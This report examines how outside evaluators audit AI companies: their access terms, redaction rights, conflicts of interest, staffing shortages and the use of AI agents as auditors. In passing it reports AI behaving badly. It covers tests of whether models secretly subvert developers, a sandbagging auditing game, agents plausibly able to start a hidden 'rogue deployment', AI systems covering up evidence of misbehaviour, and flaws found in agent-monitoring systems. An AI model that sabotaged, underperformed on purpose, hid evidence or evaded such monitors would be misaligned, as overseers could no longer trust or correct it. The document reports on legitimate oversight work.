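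Charnock and colleagues found that the time testers get with a model ranges from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. Longer evaluations let testers design methods for the particular model, fix faulty tests and rerun them, which reduces both false alarms and missed dangers. Continued access to the same version afterwards would let others repeat the work. All this takes up the vendor's staff time, but Charnock and colleagues think agreed standards would save some of the time now spent negotiating terms. To limit the security risk, they suggest accounts that expire, records of which files a tester opened, and access limited to what the work requires.

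The visits to OpenAI show how much a few extra days can matter. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back after each of METR's first two draft reports pointed out gaps or unanswered questions about the data. Until the third visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Most of the 1,300 they eventually reviewed arrived in the last two days.

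## Evaluators placed inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the vendor for weeks or months, using its internal systems and talking to its staff. This gives an outsider more access than any other liaison arrangement, mainly because the evaluator doesn't have to know in advance what to ask for. They can browse the company's documents and talk to the engineers who wrote them. By contrast, METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face break-in and had to request every batch of transcripts.

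On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. It included a pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), that each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed itself immediately, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

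### A three-week trial at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at the company, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The two had access to internal code and documentation and could talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's own devices, which never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities in the systems OpenAI uses to monitor and restrict its AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended.

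OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. They have not verified the fixes, which an evaluator who stayed on could have tested. The researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so some of what they described had probably changed before anyone outside read about it.

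### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the unpublished material and publish their conclusions. According to a second Reuters report, also carried by CNA, six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

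Excluding customer data keeps evaluators from reading the questions that clinicians at a customer like the hospital group ask, but it also means evaluators will struggle to confirm that none of that data ended up in training. Excluding the architecture, the design of the network, makes safety harder to evaluate too. A model's design helps determine how much of its reasoning appears as readable text, which was one of the assumptions METR asked Anthropic to confirm in 2025.

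METR's terms are the most generous of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. The third, which so far only METR has, adds the employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after that. A buyer who reads a reassuring report by one of Anthropic's evaluators needs to know the evaluator's tier, because the company can stop first-tier evaluators from publishing worrying reports.

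### Four agreements at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups of assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Each assessor gets only what it and OpenAI agree its task needs. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, describes the four tasks and quotes at length from the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo Research.

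| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Needs OpenAI's attestation, or its own proof, to publish what staff say |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Covers that one run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
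| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Lasts six weeks; cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Study models' internals to monitor and debug training | Works primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a search of the records may miss plans that leave no readable trace.

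Apollo's rules on talking to OpenAI staff are stricter than METR's were during its 2025 review of Anthropic, when METR could contact employees privately. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes a list of employees approved to talk to Apollo. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

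The attestation rule has a decent argument behind it. An engineer's passing remark may be wrong, and asking for a formal statement makes the company check. If the company refuses, readers can also see the gap, though the reason might be confidentiality rather than guilt. The approved list is harder to defend. An employee with bad news who isn't on the list must tell the company about the contact before the evaluator can discuss the matter properly, and employees with the most worrying information are probably the most likely to be put off.

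### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Her account fits the passages Mowshowitz quotes, which offer Apollo and Transluce contact with researchers but do not mention it for METR. She also pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. An evaluator who could read them might learn that engineers are worried about something months before anyone puts it in a report.

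Mowshowitz mainly objects to the assessors' tasks. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first task in the pledge that Altman said he would match. OpenAI also acknowledges in a footnote that METR's study is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also links the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary deal from September in which companies accepted independent assessment of their safety controls.

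The agreements probably satisfy the accord, as Mowshowitz concedes. They also go well beyond ordinary outside testing, because Apollo will see training data, which the evaluators in the survey by Brundage and colleagues rarely if ever saw. But evaluators working under the agreements do not yet have the "employee-like access" Altman promised, because they are on short contracts, have no Slack access and need permission to talk to most of their colleagues. OpenAI calls this a first phase. It and Transluce intend to run a second study of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect releases.

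### Three dismissals

Between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, according to Mowshowitz, had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation. A company spokesperson said the three had been "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Formosa Deportiva's copy of a CNBC report, gives both accounts. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed the two researchers' account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

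Both accounts could be true. A helpful message to an evaluator might well contain information that company policy restricts, and a company with trade secrets has to enforce a policy like that. Judging whether the dismissals were fair would require knowing what the three shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had already cleared those people to receive it.

The effect on other employees is the same either way. Embedded evaluators rely on staff to tell them what they have missed, and staff who have just watched three colleagues lose their jobs over handling information will be careful about what they say. The three former employees now regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge and argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. Balesni recalls that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company,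 and that he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access.

### Trade secrets and redaction rights

AI companies worry that embedded evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Escorting evaluators, having them use company devices and putting some categories of information off limits reduce that risk. The companies rely on redaction rights to keep secrets out of published reports. Earlier in October, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. One source told Reuters that Anthropic later became more open in its negotiations.

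On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It didn't ask for the right to publish everything. Under METR's approach, a company can still remove a secret, but readers learn that something is missing and whether the conclusions depended on it. The agreements differ most on this point:

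| Arrangement | What the company can remove | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's trial at OpenAI | Sensitive information | Could not disclose the redactions independently |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended significantly on them |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Narrowly defined information, with no veto over findings on risks, incidents or practices | Can publicly question a redaction without revealing the text |
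| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

The trial at OpenAI had the worst terms for readers, who could not tell from the summary how much the company had cut. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

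Even good rules leave a conflict, because the same information can be both a trade secret and important evidence about risk. For example, an explanation of why a company's research has doubled in speed would show rivals what to copy, but the public has good reason to worry about such a speedup. Other evidence, such as a record of a model deceiving its supervisors, may reveal little that a competitor could use.

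### What METR learned about Anthropic's research

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI systems at Anthropic were greatly speeding up the development of better AI systems, and it published its findings on 5 November. Such a speed-up could cause dangerous abilities to appear suddenly. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the study began well before the embedded-evaluator programme and is separate from it. The study is still the best published example of what evaluators can produce with a long stay and deep access.

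Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Over eleven weeks, that is roughly 27 person-weeks, far more than the Hugging Face investigation had. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw results for unreleased Anthropic models.

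METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It based this mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

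METR also estimated that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

The most useful result for an auditor may be a comparison of the public version of Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models with the fuller private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

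KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The report's wording could have been literally true and still left readers with too low an estimate. Querying Claude would not have revealed this, because the problem was in how Anthropic described its own evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

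Readers can check much less of the evidence than METR could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

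McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. That is a serious argument, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and an outsider who hasn't seen the evidence can't easily tell how much of it should have been redacted. The narrower redaction terms that Anthropic has since given METR's embedded team might not have changed much, because the causes of a research speed-up would probably count as a trade secret under any definition.

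### Weighing a conclusion without its evidence

METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). How much to trust it depends on the conclusion. The figure of 1.9 comes with a confidence interval, a named index and a list of alternatives, so a sceptic can dispute the specifics. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The case for a change in pace therefore depends on the unreleased models. If Anthropic eventually sells them, outsiders will be able to run the benchmarks themselves and check the scores.

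The estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration deserves less weight, because it is a judgement that other experts might not share. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. METR's statement that it saw no significant bottleneck to further progress over the next twelve months deserves even less weight, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR also said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study and that it was not confident in the conclusion.

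Redaction can also distort how people read the remaining evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual productivity gains do not speed up the whole company by the same amount. But Anthropic allowed METR to publish the number, which is memorable, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* included it among the report's key takeaways. The evidence METR thought most informative was redacted, so news coverage could not include it.

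METR was able to publish its view that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration, which is a good sign of independence because Anthropic had no obvious reason to want that said. The doubling is a less clear case. Amodei had been warning that AI was speeding up AI research, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so news of rapid progress was not necessarily unwelcome. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which offers some reassurance, since evidence that changes an evaluator's mind is more persuasive than evidence that confirms what it already thought.

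The difference between hiding evidence and changing a verdict is large enough to calculate. Suppose the hospital thinks a vendor's safety claim is as likely to be true as false, and an embedded evaluator reaches the right answer nine times in ten. If the vendor cannot influence the verdict, a favourable report raises the probability that the claim is true to 90%, even if every page of evidence is blacked out. Now suppose the vendor's cuts can make half of all unfavourable reports read like favourable ones. A true claim would get a favourable report 95% of the time and a false claim 55% of the time, so

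probability that the claim is true = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.55) ≈ 63%

The numbers are invented, but they show why a ban on vetoes is more useful to a reader than a few extra pages of data. The ban doesn't guarantee the evaluator's competence, which the figure of nine in ten represents. Readers normally judge competence by checking the work. When they can't, a second evaluator with access to the same hidden evidence could do some of the checking for them, if it reached its own view before reading the first one's report.

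### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. But according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025.

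A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. The danger is familiar from accountancy, where a firm that also sells other services to a client may, consciously or not, go easy on the audit to protect that business.

Anthropic has disclosed both the partnership and the funding, and it acknowledges that the industry has not settled how to pay for this work. It is also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and a firm of Accenture's size is unlikely to depend on one client. But the joint business group depends on good relations with Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own standard of independence. Accenture's findings could still be useful to Anthropic's engineers, but as public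 assurance they deserve less weight than METR's, and even less while Accenture has narrower publication rights.

### The comparison with bank examiners

In his pledge, Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. In both cases, an outsider sees how people make decisions and can ask about a problem while it is still developing.

American bank examiners can demand a bank's records by law, and their agencies can fine a bank or order it to change its practices. METR has no such powers. Gyges, writing a month before Anthropic announced its terms, objected that METR would have no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The terms have since given METR valuable rights to publish, but those rights come from an agreement with the company, not from a statute. METR's staff had future invitations in mind when they drafted the Hugging Face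 report, a concern that an examiner with a legal right of entry has much less reason to share.

Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

Bank examination and embedded AI evaluation both involve secrecy. Bank examiners' reports are normally confidential, and the public tolerates this because the people who read them have the power to act. METR has no such power, so its influence depends on what it can tell the public, governments and the vendor's customers. Redaction therefore reduces an embedded evaluator's influence more than it would a bank examiner's.

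The comparison with bank examiners also makes the AI companies' arrangements look better staffed than they are. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand, who owns a security testing firm, welcomes the arrangement as the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security company, also prefers it to nothing, but points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the volume of documents that employee-level access brings.

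## The supply of people who can do the work

CNBC (2026) reported in October that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, six of whom now work inside Anthropic. Putting six people in each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would take 36 people, more than METR's whole staff the previous summer.

### Skills that few people combine

Brundage and colleagues say auditors need deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. Some audits also need a specialist, for instance in biological weapons. The hospital's three questions each need different skills. Pharmacists can judge dosing answers, but someone has to know how to draw a fair sample of questions. An auditor checking whether patient records were in the training data needs to understand how vendors collect and filter text, or they won't notice that a search was too narrow. Looking for a hidden condition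 takes a machine-learning researcher who can work with activations and a security tester who would think to check the router. Someone must also know audit methods, including how to turn a vague assurance into a claim that evidence could contradict.

Each of these skills takes years to learn, and people who have several of them are much rarer than people who have one. Suppose 10,000 people understand how companies train large models, one in twenty of them can also run a competent security test, and one in twenty of those knows enough biology to recognise a dangerous answer. Only 25 people then have all three skills. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would also shrink the pool sharply.

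A team can combine skills that no single member has. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a lead auditor bring in subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit. For example, a large accounting firm could contribute audit method while a small evaluator contributes technical knowledge. Security skills are the easiest to buy because penetration testing is already an established industry. But if one contractor checks whether an intruder could steal the model's weights and another checks the model's behaviour, both may overlook the risk that an intruder could poison the training data. The lead auditor has to know enough about both subjects to notice the omission, so a team still needs at least one person with mixed skills.

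Skill also affects how an auditor interprets evidence. In the sandbagging game, the auditors concluded that Cedar was not sandbagging, even though their own probe readings indicated that it was.

### A few dozen organisations

Andrew Freedman told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for government-licensed evaluators. Most organisations in the field are small, but some have recently become much richer. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In November 2025, it was still appealing for money, saying that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million well in 2026. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is a very large increase, although the totals aren't strictly comparable, because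 the 2024 total counts one year's contributions and the later one counts promises, which donors may pay over several years.

Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on tasks from fields such as law and finance, raised $40 million in August. Its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year. Inc. Russia reported a slightly earlier count of 25, with plans to hire another 10 to 15. Model developers pay Vals for the tests, which Krishnan compares to students paying to take a university entrance exam.

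The evaluator Vals tripled in size within a year. But its work may be easier to staff than an investigation inside a vendor, because a lawyer can help write a good legal test without knowing how the vendor trained the model.

Governments have also turned to private companies to test models. In February 2025, the US institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure and still wouldn't meet demand. Scale stood to gain from this argument, though it may be true. Scale's main business is supplying training data for AI, so the institute got more testers but gave up some independence.

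### Is there really a shortage?

Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed but couldn't find enough researchers. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, which draws on the interview, reports that METR then had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. A Chinese account of the same interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), adds that Barnes would ideally like the team to be many times larger.

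This is one employer's description of its own difficulties, which is weaker evidence than a measured shortage. To measure a shortage, a researcher would count the vacancies, record how long they stayed open and find out how many suitable candidates turned the job down. An employer may also struggle to hire because its standards are very high, or because it has too few experienced people to train new ones. Asking a thousand employers whether they were short of staff would have the same weakness, because their answers would still reflect what they wanted, not what they had tried to hire.

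Advertised pay is partial evidence about the supply of qualified people. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* lists a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, with more for exceptional candidates. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a hostile commentary on METR's search for a digital forensics specialist, quotes the advertised range for that job. For comparison, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* describes a safety research post at OpenAI.

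| Post | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|
| METR, research | $250,000 to $450,000 |
| METR, digital forensics | $402,048 to $578,583 |
| OpenAI, safety research | $295,000 to $445,000 |

METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies, and these figures support that, but they exclude shares. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, while METR, as a non-profit, has none to give. A researcher who expects OpenAI's shares to rise would give up far more by choosing METR than the table shows.

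High pay suggests that the skills are scarce, but it doesn't show a particular lack of auditors, because AI companies want the same people to build models. A lack of money does not seem to be keeping METR small. At the middle of its research range, $350,000, the $71 million would cover the base salaries of 50 people for about four years, before any other expenses. Higher offers may also leave the overall shortage unchanged, because hiring someone from another safety group or a vendor's own safety team doesn't increase the total number of people doing safety work.

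### Ties to the companies

The people who best understand how frontier models work have often worked for the companies that make them. Barnes came from OpenAI and had also worked at DeepMind. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

Many of these experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues concede that excluding all of them might leave too few auditors, so they would ban direct shareholdings only for lead auditors and require everyone else to disclose theirs. Former employees of a private company may have no quick way to sell their shares. Brundage and colleagues also favour cooling-off periods, during which someone who has left a vendor can't audit it. A long wait would increase independence but leave an auditor's knowledge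 out of date, so they suggest, as a compromise, that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, worry about assessors who later take jobs at companies they have evaluated, as regulators sometimes do. An assessor who hopes for such a job may go easy on the company long before applying. METR's new conflict-of-interest policy balances "required skills and potential bias", according to a METR disclosure quoted by NPR. METR therefore accepts some risk of bias when the alternative is an investigator who doesn't understand the system.

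Audit firms also have few potential clients, because few companies build frontier models. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees counts as a threat to its independence. A specialist that earned equal fees from the six companies in the White House Accord would get about 17% from each, which exceeds both thresholds. It would need at least seven equal clients to get below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

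### Talent or access?

In a public exchange in 2024, an Anthropic employee said they knew of no outside organisation that could carry out a full audit of an AI company. Someone from METR replied that METR was somewhat short of capacity and couldn't promise to test every leading company thoroughly at short notice, but that the companies' unwillingness to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. A small staff could do some useful work, such as going through a checklist of good practice or placing one METR employee inside a company to observe.

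Each side put the main obstacle in the other's organisation, and both may have been describing a real one. If every audit needs both permission and staff, then

audits completed = the smaller of (audits vendors permit, audits evaluators can staff)

Vendor permission and evaluator staffing each limit the number of audits, and only raising the lower limit produces more. If vendors permit three audits and evaluators could staff ten, for example, hiring more people adds none. Relaxing one limit at a time and seeing whether the number of audits rises would show which one applies. Money and access both increased in 2026, so any rise in audits that year can't be clearly attributed to either.

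The evidence still favours METR's side of the argument about 2024. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. The work needed one skilled person and the company's permission. METR, an organisation of about 35 people, also produced the larger Frontier Risk Report once Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it access. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the team used the companies' most capable internal models and non-public information, such as how the companies use those models. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without humans knowing.

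Since then, the limit seems to have shifted from access to staff, at least for METR. Barnes blamed a lack of people after METR had obtained this access but before Amodei and Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators. Those promises increased demand for METR's staff much faster than METR could hire. The Anthropic employee's doubt about capacity may therefore be more accurate now than in 2024.

Other evaluators still have trouble getting access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before release but got four, according to NPR. The voluntary standard SecureBio follows says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the work is rushed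 because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Short deadlines also make the shortage of people worse. If a job would take three people 20 business days, an evaluator would need 15 people to finish it in four, assuming it could divide the work that finely, and might have nothing for most of them to do the following week. A small organisation can't keep 12 extra biologists in reserve, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests instead.

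Money still limits some evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", and asked who would pay evaluators and whether an unfavourable report would cost them business. Koivula and Tlaie make a similar point about small assessors that depend on fees from the companies they evaluate. METR's donors let it refuse such fees, so Barnes's experience is a poor guide to organisations without such donors.

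### Why deeper access takes more people

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of whole companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company says, and at the highest they should be able to detect deliberate deception. The work requires more people at each level:

| Assurance | Length | Who does the work | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | One organisation or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 |
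| Moderate | Months at least | A lead organisation, often with specialists in security or biology | $1 million or more |
| High | Several years | Several auditors and many subcontractors | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government help | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, but the figure for moderate assurance looks reasonable. Apollo's work at OpenAI will occupy six people for four months, or two person-years. At METR's middle salary, that would cost about $700,000 before overheads. Brundage and colleagues consider high assurance at least very difficult at present, and very high assurance infeasible.

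Much of the extra labour is reading. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts. If the transcripts averaged one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each. Three people working full-time would need more than ten years to read them all.

An evaluator that holds vendors' secrets also needs people to guard them. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that in March 2026, attackers found an application that a METR researcher had left exposed to the internet. They stole a key to METR's account for public models and used $600,000 of free credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice because its normal evaluations also use a lot of computing. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to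 trick its staff into giving away passwords. METR (2026) believes that neither group reached sensitive information. It has since hired a security lead and is recruiting more security staff, so some of its new hires will protect audits instead of carrying them out.

A lack of access also reduces the future supply of auditors. Outside researchers mostly practise on open models because they can get the weights. This teaches them to read activations, but not how a large company filters its data, runs its training or decides that a model is ready for release. People learn those things by working at a vendor or spending time inside one as an evaluator. When a vendor turns evaluators away, it loses an audit and keeps them from gaining the experience they would need for the next one.

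Auditing games could provide some of the missing training. An auditor who wrongly clears a real model may never find out, but in a game, someone knows the right answer and can explain the mistake. The blue team that cleared Cedar probably learned more from its error than it would have from another inconclusive test of a commercial model.

### Using AI agents as auditors

AI agents can already do some of this work cheaply. On the assumptions above, reading all the Hugging Face transcripts by hand at METR's middle salary would have cost more than $11 million. The model that did most of the reading used about $400,000 of credits. METR also uses automated monitors to look for cheating and deliberate underperformance in its evaluations, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the team has improved these monitors.

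Experiments suggest that agents are better at generating leads than at reaching conclusions. The best-equipped agent in *AuditBench* succeeded in 58% of its audits, but it made ten guesses in each, or about 17 for every success. If an expert took an hour to check each guess, every success would require about 17 hours of expert time, which might be worthwhile for a serious fault. But on a model with nothing wrong, an agent with the same instructions would still submit ten guesses, and the expert would spend ten hours finding that all of them were false.

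The mistakes of the model that read the Hugging Face transcripts showed that the agent also needs auditing. One of Ottenheimer's main complaints is that this model had taken part in the incident. An auditor could use another vendor's model, but then the audited company's confidential records might pass through a competitor's servers. An open model running on the company's own machines would avoid that problem, though it might read the records less well.

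The records may become less reliable too. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their tools for observing them as carefully as other critical security systems. An agent that reads altered logs will reach the wrong conclusion even if it makes no mistakes. Long-run savings are also uncertain. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper, but say auditors may need to spend more on computing as the consequences of missing a problem grow.

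The hospital could use an agent on a smaller scale. At a minute an answer, its pharmacists would need 50 hours to judge all 3,000 dosing answers. If an agent judged them first and passed every one, the pharmacists could check a random 300 in five hours. But if they found nothing unsafe, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1%, compared with 0.1% if they had read all 3,000 and found nothing unsafe. The hospital would save 45 hours but have to accept the higher limit, unless it already had good evidence that the agent could recognise an unsafe dose.

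## In-house and outsourced security testing compared

The hospital group is testing its own product when it checks the dosing answers, whether pharmacists or an AI agent do the checking. The vendor decides who attacks the underlying model. People call both jobs security testing, and arguments about outsourcing often confuse the two.

A vendor decides who tests the models it builds. Its own staff can work with the weights, the training data and a version without filters, and the vendor can share some of this with a contractor. A deployer decides who tests its product, which runs on someone else's model. Its staff have the product's prompts, logs, documents and tools, but only black-box access to the model. A contractor the deployer hires gets no further access unless the vendor agrees to provide it.

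The deployer's position is still useful. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call it the most common position for an investigator and the one from which people most often first detect an incident.

### What insiders and outsiders do well

In-house testers know the system better than outsiders do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's in-house team. Its first lesson is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it, since the same language model carries more risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write a story. In one case, the weakness was an outdated component in a video-processing product rather than the model. An outsider with only a chat window would have had little reason to look there. The team also found that simple hand-written attacks often work as well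 as attacks that need the model's gradients, which is encouraging for deployers without access to them.

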